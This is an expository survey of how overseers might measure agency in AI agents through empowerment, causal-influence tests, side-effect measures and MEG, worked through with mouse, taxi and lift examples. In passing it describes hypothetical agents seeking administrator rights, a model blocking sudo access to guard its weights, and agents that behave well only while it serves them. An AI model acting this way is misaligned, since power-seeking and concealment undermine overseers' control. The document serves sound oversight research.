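# Empowerment, causal influence and side effects as measures of agency in AI agents

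## What it would mean to measure agency from outside

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out the steps of a task itself. Measures of agency are numbers that researchers compute from the system's actions and their results to judge how strongly it influences events and whether it directs them toward some goal. These measures draw on information theory, the mathematics of cause and effect, and work on training robots to do a job without breaking things.

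Overseers would use these numbers. An overseer might be a company that has given an agent access to its email, or the safety team at the laboratory that trained the model. Overseers can read the log of what the agent did and check what changed afterwards, but the log doesn't record the agent's aims. They usually guess an aim and build a test for it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that a test built around chosen goals can miss an agent pursuing an objective that nobody thought to include. Sometimes the overseer has a suspicion but no particular goal to test. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing its users' preferences, without knowing in what direction. Overseers would like a score that rises when behaviour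 is aimed at a goal, whatever that goal is.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to how it acts as an agent. A questionnaire gives the model a short description of a situation and a few fixed options, whereas an agent at work receives a long, messy stream of emails, files and chat, has to infer the relevant facts, and then acts through tools. The researchers call their case preliminary and say that whether answers carry over to conduct is an open empirical question. They are also doubtful about looking inside the model, because they think nobody yet understands model internals well enough to judge safety rigorously from them. If neither answers nor internals are a reliable guide, the remaining option is to measure behaviour.

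Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, say that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agents. They distrust purely behavioural methods because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill, and an agent with bad aims may behave well as long as that serves them. They therefore combine behavioural measurement with probes of the model's internal states.

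### Agents, states and policies

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.) OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence from the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model's control over how it works. Neither requires the agent to have goals beyond the task.

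For measurement, a language model agent can be described simply as a language model that acts in several steps through tools, such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, converts incoming information into text the model can read and the model's text into commands a computer can run.

Researchers use terms from decision theory to describe what such an agent does. The *state* is the condition of the agent's surroundings at one moment, including which files exist and which emails have been sent. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in that state. The *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. A *trajectory* is the record of alternating states and actions in one complete run.

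Anyone working from logs faces two complications. First, the agent usually receives a description of the state rather than the state itself, and many descriptions can fit one state. In Song and colleagues' example, one message might give a simulated agent's position as "the agent is at (1,2)" and another as "located at x=1, y=2". Second, the policy depends on the prompt as well as the model, so the same model with new instructions is a different agent for these purposes.

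An outside overseer can't see an agent's policy directly and has to estimate it from trajectories. Arghal and colleagues did this by counting. They ran their agent ten times through each of a set of small mazes and used the fraction of times it chose each move as the probability of that move. Counting works in a maze because the agent keeps returning to the same few squares. An agent answering email may never encounter the same state twice, so the overseer needs a way to decide which situations are alike.

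### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the measures come in *bits*, a unit of uncertainty. The uncertainty about a variable X is its *entropy*:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of X and p(x) is the probability of each. For a fair coin this gives exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since a bet on heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

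*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result, but gets it wrong at random one time in ten. Before the call, the listener's uncertainty is 1 bit. After the call, the side the friend names has a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The call therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. It would carry none if the friend called at random, but the full bit if the friend always lied, because a listener who knew this could reverse every call. Some authors use natural logarithms and report *nats* instead; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats, so the call that is wrong one time in ten carries 0.37 nats.

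The mutual information between an agent's action and the later state of the world measures how much knowing the action helps in working out what happened next. Two properties limit its usefulness to an overseer. First, it depends on the agent's policy as well as its surroundings. An agent that always presses the left of two buttons scores zero, even if the right one would cut the power to the building, because its action never varies. Second, mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so it shows that two things are related but does not show which of them, if either, causes the other. Umbrellas carry information about wet pavements, for example, but do not make them wet. To find the *causal influence* of an action, a researcher has to set the action from outside and compare the outcomes, instead of only observing which actions and outcomes occur together.

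### Capability, goal-directedness, power-seeking and harm

Discussions of dangerous agents often conflate these four. Capability is the easiest to separate from the others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say a system is capable of something when it would usually succeed if it tried, and they contrast this with a *propensity*, a tendency to do it. For example, a model may be able to teach someone to develop a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so.

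Testing has concentrated on capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that also measuring propensities improves predictions of how a system will perform. In the usual statistical model of test-taking, more ability raises the chance of success, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong for a task. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, therefore give each test question a band on a scale from −3 to +3, and a system should do well when its level falls inside the band. One of their 28 propensities is "need for power", the tendency to seek personal impact or control. So far they have checked the labels on the test questions but have not measured the propensities of any AI system. A battery of this kind tests only for the propensities on its list, so an overseer who wants warning of an unlisted aim needs a different kind of measure.

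*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which aiming at some outcome explains an agent's behaviour. *Power-seeking* is gaining resources, access or freedom from oversight beyond what the task needs. Both are propensities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, lists capabilities and propensities separately, but it puts "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" in a single entry. Harm is a fact about outcomes rather than a propensity, so the same command may be harmless on a test server and disastrous on a live one.

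Imagine an accounts department that gives four agents the same job, matching invoices to payments. One passed every test of bookkeeping before it arrived, but on the job it opens files at random and closes them again: capability, with nothing else. Another works at the task all day, rereading and retrying, and misreads so many figures that it never makes a match. It is goal-directed and gets nowhere. Another begins every job by requesting administrator rights, because the examples in its training data began that way, then makes no use of them and matches nothing. That is power-seeking in the sense above, though no aim lies behind it. The last has a faulty script that feeds it garbled commands, and one of them deletes the invoices. The firm has suffered harm from an agent that was not pursuing anything. (The separation can never be perfect, since whatever an agent does shows that it was able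 to do it. "Capability" here means skill at the assigned task.)

These mix-ups happen with real systems. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models from early 2025 to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements. Most did reasonably well when that was the whole task and much worse when it was one step in building a tower, often because they took fewer measurements. Someone who saw only the towers might conclude that the models could not measure. To avoid this mistake, Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a propensity to use whatever capabilities one has toward a given goal, so an agent can be fully goal-directed and still fail.

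The four are distinct but related. Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI system to use unethical means toward a longer-term end, and gaining resources is useful for many ends. But an overseer cannot tell from a log of deleted invoices whether a bad script or a bad goal caused the deletions. The think tank CSIS, in its guide to evaluating models, places current cases of misbehaviour in a gray area between unintentional harmful actions and persistent harmful goals, two problems to which an overseer would respond very differently.

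### Three families of measure

*Empowerment* is the most information an agent's actions could carry about later states, regardless of what the agent actually does. A variant, *effective empowerment*, is the amount its actions carry under the policy it follows.

*Causal tests* check whether an agent's behaviour depends on its effects, for instance by changing the results of the agent's actions and seeing whether it acts differently. A related score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict the agent's choices by assuming it is pursuing a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

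*Side-effect measures* compare the world after the agent acts with a baseline, such as how the world would have been if the agent had done nothing. They count the differences that the task did not require.

Most of these tools were first developed for purposes other than detecting agency. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as "how much control or influence" an agent has (quoted in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, 2025). *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes it as an objective for intrinsic motivation, a drive that gives a robot or simulated creature something to do when there are no external rewards. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) sets out the underlying idea that organisms act to keep or increase their empowerment. An agent built on this principle maximises its empowerment score.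 An overseer wants to measure the same score for an agent built on some other principle, and in that case a high value means only that the agent *could* do a lot. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies empowerment to a person working alongside a robot, states explicitly that the maximising behaviour in the definition is a way to score a situation and does not predict what the person will do.

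Researchers used the diagrams behind the causal tests mainly to analyse incentives, that is, which parts of the world a system would gain from influencing, given its objective. They devised side-effect measures as penalties to subtract from an agent's reward in training, so that it would learn to fetch the box without breaking things in its way. MEG is an exception, because MacDermott and colleagues designed it from the start to measure goal-directedness. They based it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it.

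### A mouse, some cheese and a vase

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate MEG with an example that can be worked through by hand. A mouse stands at the centre of a corridor, with a piece of cheese to its left or right with equal chance. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on. It moves once, left or right, and gets the cheese if it moves towards it. Their corridor contains nothing else, but we can add a side effect by placing a vase in the right-hand passage that breaks if the mouse goes that way.

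At the start, the cheese is on the left or the right, and a vase is intact. The mouse can go left or right. Two numbers describe its policy completely: the probability that it goes right when the cheese is on the right, and the probability that it goes right when the cheese is on the left. The task, insofar as one has been set, is to get the cheese, and it doesn't include breaking the vase.

Suppose an overseer watches a single run in which the cheese is on the right, the mouse goes right, and the vase breaks. A mouse that always heads for the cheese would do this, but so would one that always turns right, one that is trying to break the vase, and, half the time, one that moves at random. The overseer cannot tell from one run which of these mice it is watching. More runs, with the cheese sometimes on the left, will distinguish the cheese-seeker from the others, but someone will also have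 to move the vase to distinguish the mouse that always turns right from the one that is trying to break the vase.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) compares the mouse in the corridor with a language model on a server. The model's possible goal is to block "sudo" access, the administrator's command that would let people reach its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is an objective answer about the goal in either case. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or tomorrow, or it may only want not to be hungry. A goal can always be described more finely, and the same behaviour may fit several descriptions. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure of the system itself. The difficulty is mild in the corridor, because whoever sets up the example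 decides that there is one piece of cheese and one move, with nothing afterwards. On a server, the overseer has to choose which outcomes count as candidate goals before computing a score for any of them.

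## Theory of empowerment: how much an agent's actions can determine

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *Empowerment* (2005) while looking for a utility function, a score that ranks situations from worse to better, that would suit any organism. The usual scores are specific to the organism, such as sugar concentration for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee or money for a person. All three give the organism more options. A well-fed bacterium lives longer and can reach more places, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and money opens up opportunities. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that a position with more available moves is usually better. The researchers hypothesized that a general score for options could help individuals survive, and so make evolution faster than it could be with feedback from deaths alone.

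Counting the available actions doesn't measure how much an agent can determine, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. The theory of empowerment therefore uses information theory.

### The original definition

A *channel*, in that mathematics, is a table of probabilities. For each signal a sender can transmit, it gives the chance that the receiver gets each possible signal. The mutual information between the two ends depends on how often the sender uses each signal, and the *capacity* of the channel is the highest mutual information that any mixture of signals achieves. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the transmitted signal, its sensor reading some steps later as the received signal, and everything in between, including the agent's own body, as the channel:

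empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all choices of p(aⁿ)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading n steps later, and p(aⁿ) is the probability of each sequence. If the world is fully predictable, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about, so an agent with eight possible readings has 3 bits of empowerment. An agent that gets the same reading whatever it does has zero empowerment.

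The number n is called the *horizon*, and a short horizon misses slow effects. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The taxi has six actions (four moves, pick up and drop off), which makes 216 possible three-action sequences. Many end in the same state, so empowerment in the plotted situations ranged from only about 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to roughly 5 to 16 distinct outcomes. Central squares scored higher than corners. A waiting passenger also raised the scores of squares up to two steps away, but no farther, because the taxi needs one of its three actions for the pick-up.

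The formula ends at the agent's own sensor, so influence that the agent can't perceive doesn't count. A neurosurgeon might see that a person can make a certain neuron fire, but if the person never notices any result, this control adds nothing to the person's empowerment. A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), describes empowerment as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism". Leaving out unseen effects makes sense for an animal choosing where to go, but an overseer cares about an agent's effects whether or not the agent perceives them.

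Measuring empowerment by the effect of actions on sensor readings also lets an agent score highly without having much influence over the world. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that in a text world, a command that echoes what the agent types would give it nearly the maximum score. A mirror would do much the same for a robot with a camera. Many later researchers therefore replace the sensor reading with the state of the world.

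An agent's empowerment depends on where it is, even when its sensor and actions are held fixed. Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design sensors for a simulated agent on a grid with a signal source in the middle. The agent could stay put or move one square per step, and its sensor could have at most 20 different readings. For an agent starting at the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits over four steps, the maximum for 20 readings. For an agent starting 20 squares away along both axes, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits.

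### What the maximum is for

Empowerment uses the action probabilities that maximize mutual information because equal probabilities, though simpler, can understate how much an agent's choice affects the outcome. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. If every action is equally likely, the agent reaches state 1 with probability 0.99. The outcome is almost certain in advance, so learning the action gives an observer only about 0.056 nats of information about it. But the agent can choose either state. Mutual information reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when the action leading to state 2 has probability one half and the other 99 actions share the remaining half.

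The gap between the two methods can widen with the horizon. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions in a world of three states, one of them a dead end. From one starting state, the two actions lead to different states, so both methods give two effective outcomes one step ahead. Over five steps there are 32 action sequences, many of which finish in the dead end. Weighting these sequences equally gives 1.14 effective outcomes, while the capacity still corresponds to 2.

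Maximising also gives empowerment a causal meaning, which ordinary mutual information lacks. Capacity assumes complete control over the channel's input, so no hidden common cause can link the action to the result. For example, opening and closing umbrellas at will doesn't change how wet the pavement is, so the channel from umbrellas to pavement has zero capacity.

Calculating empowerment requires knowing where every sequence of actions would lead, including those the agent has never tried. This is easy for a taxi with 216 sequences but infeasible for an agent that can write any email. Even if the calculation were possible, the result might be useless. Cannell observes that certain strings of characters, typed onto the internet today, would give the typist control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Judged by capacity alone, everyone with a keyboard can take that money, although nobody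 can work out what to type.

Another limitation of the original definition is that the agent must choose its whole action sequence in advance and can't respond to what it observes along the way. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, by Abel, Bowling and colleagues, follows a 2011 version by Capdepuy in which each action may depend on what the agent has observed so far. This version replaces mutual information with *directed information*, which is the sum over steps of how much information the actions so far provide about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already provided. This separates the agent's influence on the world from the world's influence on the agent.

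### Effective empowerment

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained simulated assistants to increase a simulated person's influence over future events without guessing what the person wanted. They had samples of how the person behaved, but none of how a more capable person might behave, so they dropped the maximum from the definition of empowerment. They measured the mutual information under the policy actually in use and called it *effective empowerment*. Song and colleagues then adapted this measure to language model agents, whose transcripts also record only what the agent did.

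The calculation starts from a single state s, such as a half-completed form on a web page. Each time the agent is in s, we record its action a and the state of the world some time later, s*. If the action helps to predict s*, P(s* | s, a) tends to be larger than P(s* | s). The average logarithm of their ratio is the *conditional mutual information*, I(a; s* | s). "Conditional" means that we compare only actions taken from the same state. Without that restriction, an agent that saves its work whenever a shutdown warning appears would seem to control the shutdown.

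"Some time later" needs a definition too. Song and colleagues draw the delay at random, giving a delay of k steps the probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the average delay is nine steps, and longer delays become steadily rarer. During the delay the agent carries on with its usual policy. The last step is to average over the states that the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them:

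E(π) = average of I(a; s* | s) over the states s visited under π

(Myers and colleagues add up the terms over a run instead, giving less weight to later ones.)

Effective empowerment can't exceed the capacity of the same channel, because capacity is the maximum over all distributions of actions, including the agent's actual one. It can be much lower, even for capable agents. A lift with 64 buttons, one for each floor, has a capacity of log₂ 64 = 6 bits over one ride, whoever is inside. A toddler who presses a button at random also has an effective empowerment of 6 bits, because the button completely determines the floor. A resident who always goes home to the twelfth floor has an effective empowerment of zero, because her choice never varies.

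I(a; s* | s) is also zero for any agent that always makes the same choice in a given state, however clever the choice, because it can never exceed the entropy of the action in that state. The action can vary only if the policy is random or depends on something the recorded state leaves out, such as instructions that differ from run to run. The score also leaves out powers the agent never uses, such as administrator rights, though an overseer would want to know about them.

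Dropping the maximum also removes the guarantee that the measure reflects only what the agent's actions cause. Suppose an agent receives a private notice that the server is about to shut down, and saves its work. If the overseer's record of the state omits the notice, saving will predict the shutdown even after conditioning on the state, and the agent will get credit for a shutdown it did not cause.

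### The bound on average reward

Effective empowerment makes no reference to goals, but Myers and colleagues proved a link to achieving them, which Song and colleagues adapted to language model agents:

√E ≤ (β/e) J

E is effective empowerment in nats, J is the agent's expected reward averaged over many possible goals, e is the constant (about 2.718), and β measures how reliably the agent prefers better actions. Rearranged, the inequality is J ≥ (e/β)√E, so higher effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of J. The inequality depends on four assumptions.

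The theorem assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states, meaning the agent's goal is drawn at random and no state is more likely to be valuable than any other. In an accounts department, for example, a scrambled ledger would be as likely a goal as a balanced one. Myers and colleagues suggest reading the random goal as uncertainty about one person's aims or as a population of people with different aims. They say that other distributions of goals would require a correction term.

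The proof assumes that the agent has some chance of reaching every state from its starting state. It uses this to conclude that, after long enough, it no longer matters where the agent was or what it did at any one moment. In office work, the assumption fails for some of the actions an overseer would worry about most, because they can't be undone. Nobody can unsend an email, and a deleted backup may be gone for good.

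The approximately rational agent follows the *Boltzmann rule*, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × the reward the agent expects from that action onwards). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more often. If β = 2 and one of two actions has an expected reward 1 higher than the other, the agent takes it about 88% of the time.

The result assumes a very long horizon. It holds when γ is "sufficiently large", meaning close enough to 1, but the theorem doesn't include a figure. Myers and colleagues' standard assistant used γ = 0.9, as did Song and colleagues when they calculated the maximum possible empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. That value gives an average horizon of nine steps, which may be far too short.

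In the proof, the direct effect of any single action fades over a very long horizon. The action can still carry information about the distant future, but only as a clue to the agent's goal, which shapes everything the agent does afterwards. Actions therefore can't carry more information about the far future than they carry about the goal. An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule reveals its goal only to the extent that some actions yield more reward than others under that goal, so if its actions reveal a lot about its goal, it must be receiving a lot of reward.

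If the inequality's assumptions hold, a high score guarantees a good average reward, but a low score doesn't imply a poor one. The guarantee is also weaker for more rational agents, which have a higher β. With E = 0.25 nats and β = e, the average reward must be at least 0.5, on a scale where Myers and colleagues put the maximum at 1. With β = 10 and the same score, the minimum drops to 0.14. An overseer doesn't know β, so can't calculate this minimum. In the version that Song and colleagues use, J also includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, so some of it may reflect randomness instead of success.

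The bigger problem for detecting agency is that the theorem assumes rationality, so it can't be evidence of it. The theorem applies only to agents that choose actions for the sake of a reward, so it isn't contradicted by the toddler in the lift, who scores 6 bits and has no destination. But inferring a goal from a high score would be circular, since the proof connects actions to the far future by assuming that the agent has a goal. If we fix a single known goal and let the horizon grow without limit, the same reasoning shows that the information in each action shrinks to zero, however purposeful the agent is. Whatever remains in the theorem's version of the score comes from uncertainty about which goal the agent has.

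Song and colleagues use the theorem more modestly, as inspiration for the hypothesis that empowerment rises and falls with average performance across varied tasks. They test this claim about capability by experiment.

### Empowerment as a universal sign of agency

The best argument for reading more into the score is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more empowerment. Cannell, who puts this most strongly, argues that wealth, health, knowledge and influence are useful for nearly every long-term aim, so intelligent agents will seek them whatever they ultimately want. Theorems on power-seeking suggest the same. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani, discusses the biological hypothesis that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment. A stronger version holds that organisms actually calculate it. The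 paper equates zero empowerment with death, which an agent with almost any unmet goal has a reason to avoid.

Simple simulations provide some evidence for this. Jung and colleagues' agents learned to balance a pole upright by maximising empowerment alone. In a maze, maximising empowerment puts an agent roughly where its expected distance to a randomly chosen goal is smallest, which is a sensible place to wait for instructions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add a mathematical argument in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proving that a person who could reliably attain many different goals must have high empowerment. Success at different goals would leave different traces in the world, and a person can't leave more distinguishable traces than the channel from their actions allows. Unlike the bound on reward, this result doesn't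 assume that the person is rational.

If all this is right, an overseer who has no idea what an agent wants could still watch for high or growing empowerment.

There are exceptions to "almost any goal". Jung and colleagues note that their method would fail if the task were to hold the pole at an oblique angle, and that all their test problems were about staying "alive" in some sense. Options are also valuable largely because people can eventually give some up for what they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and so have fewer choices of holiday. A helper that tried to preserve the couple's options would be working against them.

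Even if agents with goals always tend to want empowerment, it doesn't follow that something with empowerment has goals, which is what an overseer needs to infer. The taxi's scores came entirely from a table of which actions lead where, with no driver choosing among them. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* explains that mutual information combines how far actions control the outcome with how varied the achievable outcomes are. A rich environment provides that variety whatever the agent is like. An agent that presses buttons at random scores 6 bits in a building with 64 floors and 10 bits in one with 1,024. Klyubin and colleagues readily accept this kind of result. They describe an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not flashing did the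 animal any good.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases where one interface gives a person unlimited influence over details that matter to none of their possible goals, and another lets them reach every goal. Empowerment is higher with the first interface. In simulations of random environments, where they had deliberately excluded such cases, empowerment and goal attainment were correlated, but the same state ranked highest on both measures only about half the time.

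Checking whether an agent moves itself into positions of greater empowerment is a better test than measuring its level of empowerment, and closer to what the argument about goals predicts. But the invoice-matching agent that requests administrator rights out of habit would show the same increase. Even when the increase does come from a goal, it doesn't reveal which one. Cannell concedes that if all goals lead to the same behaviour, we may be unable to tell a selfish AI from an altruistic one by what it says and does.

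Abel and colleagues think empowerment is half of agency and *plasticity*, the extent to which what an agent observes can influence what it does, is the other half. They suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of each. This rules out a toddler who presses buttons truly at random and a machine that ignores its inputs, but little else. A thermostat counts as an agent because the room's temperature affects its switch and the switch affects the temperature. The room also counts, since Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa.

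## Theory of causal tests: does behaviour depend on what it achieves?

Causal tests of agency check whether a system behaves as it does because of what its behaviour brings about. This criterion is narrower than affecting and responding to one's surroundings, which almost everything does. A definition that broad would cover a room as well as its thermostat, making it too loose to help an overseer.

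### Causal influence

P(shutdown | save) is high in the logs of the agent that saves its work whenever it gets a shutdown notice. If an engineer makes the agent save at random times, shutdowns will be no more common after a save than at any other time. P(shutdown | do(save)) is the probability of shutdown after a save in the engineer's experiment, where "do" marks something that a person sets from outside. An action has causal influence on an outcome if setting the action differently changes the probability of the outcome.

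*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) distinguishes hard interventions from soft ones. A hard intervention sets a variable to a particular value, for example by putting the cheese on the left. A soft intervention changes the rule that produces the value, for example by making the cheese appear on the left nine times in ten.

Influence also depends on the situation. A robot arm can move a cup only when it is close enough to touch it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define control separately for each state. The agent controls part of the next state, such as the cup's position, if that part depends on the action when actions are chosen at random. They prove that testing one random policy is enough, provided it gives every action some chance, because if the cup's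 position is independent of the action under that policy, it is independent under every other policy. Unlike effective empowerment, the result therefore doesn't depend on the agent's own policy.

The score is the mutual information between the action and the object's next state when all actions are equally likely. It can't exceed the agent's one-step empowerment over the same object, because empowerment is the same mutual information under the action probabilities that maximise it. In a simulation of an arm picking up objects, the score reached 0.97 at recognising when the arm had control, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. A detector that only checked for contact reached 0.79.

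The score can't show which actions made a difference. An arm that swings away from a cup counts as a cause of the cup staying still, because a different movement would have moved the cup. Similarly, an accounts agent with permission to delete invoices has influence over them every day it leaves them alone.

In longer experiments, an intervention partway through a run changes the later states, actions and opportunities to intervene, so its effect depends on what the experimenters do afterwards. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) addresses this problem for AI agents. It randomises interventions throughout a single run and separately estimates the effect of one intervention and the effect of a policy of intervening.

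By any of these methods, a thermostat influences the temperature of a room, and a falling rock influences whatever it lands on. Some researchers call this influence agency. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) defines agency as a system's capacity to influence its own observations through its actions, which a thermostat with a temperature sensor would seem to have. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats two-way influence as only the starting point and ties agency to further properties of the exchange, such as how selective and persistent it is. An overseer who wants to find goals needs to test for some further property of this kind.

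### Systems that would adapt

The best-known proposal, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that charges the most profitable price will change it if it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price. But a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stays the same size when someone fits a wider pipe. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" in AI systems on this definition.

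Kenton and colleagues illustrate it with another mouse, one that can't see the cheese before it moves. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and a mouse that chooses left gets it 30% of the time. If the odds change so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, these two figures swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese will switch to the left once it has learned of the change. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that turns right out of habit will keep turning right in both cases.

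The mouse has to be able to learn of the change, so the formal definition gives every ordinary variable a partner, its *mechanism variable*, which holds the rule connecting that variable to its causes. The chance of slipping is the mechanism for where the mouse ends up, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice. Moving the cheese in a single run, after the mouse has settled into its habits, changes only an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to respond. Someone can instead change a mechanism by changing the odds in every run, then wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle again. The mouse is an agent if its policy responds to changes in the mechanisms of things that its choice affects.

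Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for finding agents among a list of variables. For every pair of variables, including the mechanisms, an experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and sees whether the other responds. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. In the mouse example, it draws arrows from the ice and the cheese to the policy.

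Two further experiments test why the mouse adapts. In the first, getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a means to the cheese. In the second, the mouse's choice has no effect at all, and the mouse stops adapting to the cheese as well, which shows that it had been adapting because of what its choice could achieve. The algorithm labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese its goal.

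Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under five assumptions, some of them demanding. Agents must choose optimally after every intervention. Experimenters must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents must know about these changes. One assumption also excludes some ordinary situations in which the algorithm fails. The algorithm merges a person and a robot that share a goal into a single agent, and it fails to detect an agent that can reach its goal only by shaping another agent's policy, which is roughly how threats and reputations work.

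The thermostat is a borderline case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that, similarly, in most systems that learn by trial and error, the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy is frozen and doesn't. A language model agent is harder to classify. Its weights are usually frozen too, but an engineer can tell it that the delete command now archives files. If it changes its plans accordingly, it adapts without retraining.

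Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that does nearly as well as possible after a large range of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment that determines its success, such as diagnosing a patient from a list of symptoms. They expect the theorem to extend to agents that act on their surroundings, but they haven't proved it.

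Testing for adaptation can expose influence that a designer had thought harmless. An earlier proposal for a safer content recommender rewarded it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, which supposedly removed its incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such a model to past users' clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, their clicks would change, which would change the model and then the recommender's policy. Under this reading, the recommender adapts to how its content changes people, so its influence on them is goal-directed.

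The definition gives only a yes or a no, and the answer can depend on how someone draws the diagram. MacDermott and colleagues observe that their mouse in the corridor has the same causal structure as Kenton's, but that they drew it without labelling any variables as mechanisms. Kenton's algorithm finds an agent only in the labelled drawing. The answer also depends on which variables are included. If the agent's real goal is left out, the algorithm will label whatever leads up to it as the goal. The experiments are also hard to run. An overseer can hardly change how email works across a company and wait for the agent to adjust.

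### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a graded score that could be computed without labelling mechanisms. They started from Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To turn this into a number, they had to decide what behaviour to predict from a goal and how to score the prediction.

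Clumsy agents have goals too, so a goal must be able to predict imperfect behaviour. For each average level of success possible in the task, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. A less random policy with the same success would build in an extra assumption, such as a preference for left turns. For a single choice, the most random policies follow the Boltzmann rule, and β sets the level of success. Here β can also be negative, and a large negative β gives a policy that nearly always fails. For tasks with many steps, the same rule applies with an adjustment for the randomness of later choices.

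MEG is then the improvement over chance that the best-fitting of these policies achieves in predicting the agent:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)]

The average is over what the agent actually does, the sum is over its decisions, and k is the number of options at each decision. The term log π_β(a | s) is close to zero when the agent's choice was likely given the goal, and very negative when it was unlikely. The term log(1/k) is the score for guessing uniformly at random.

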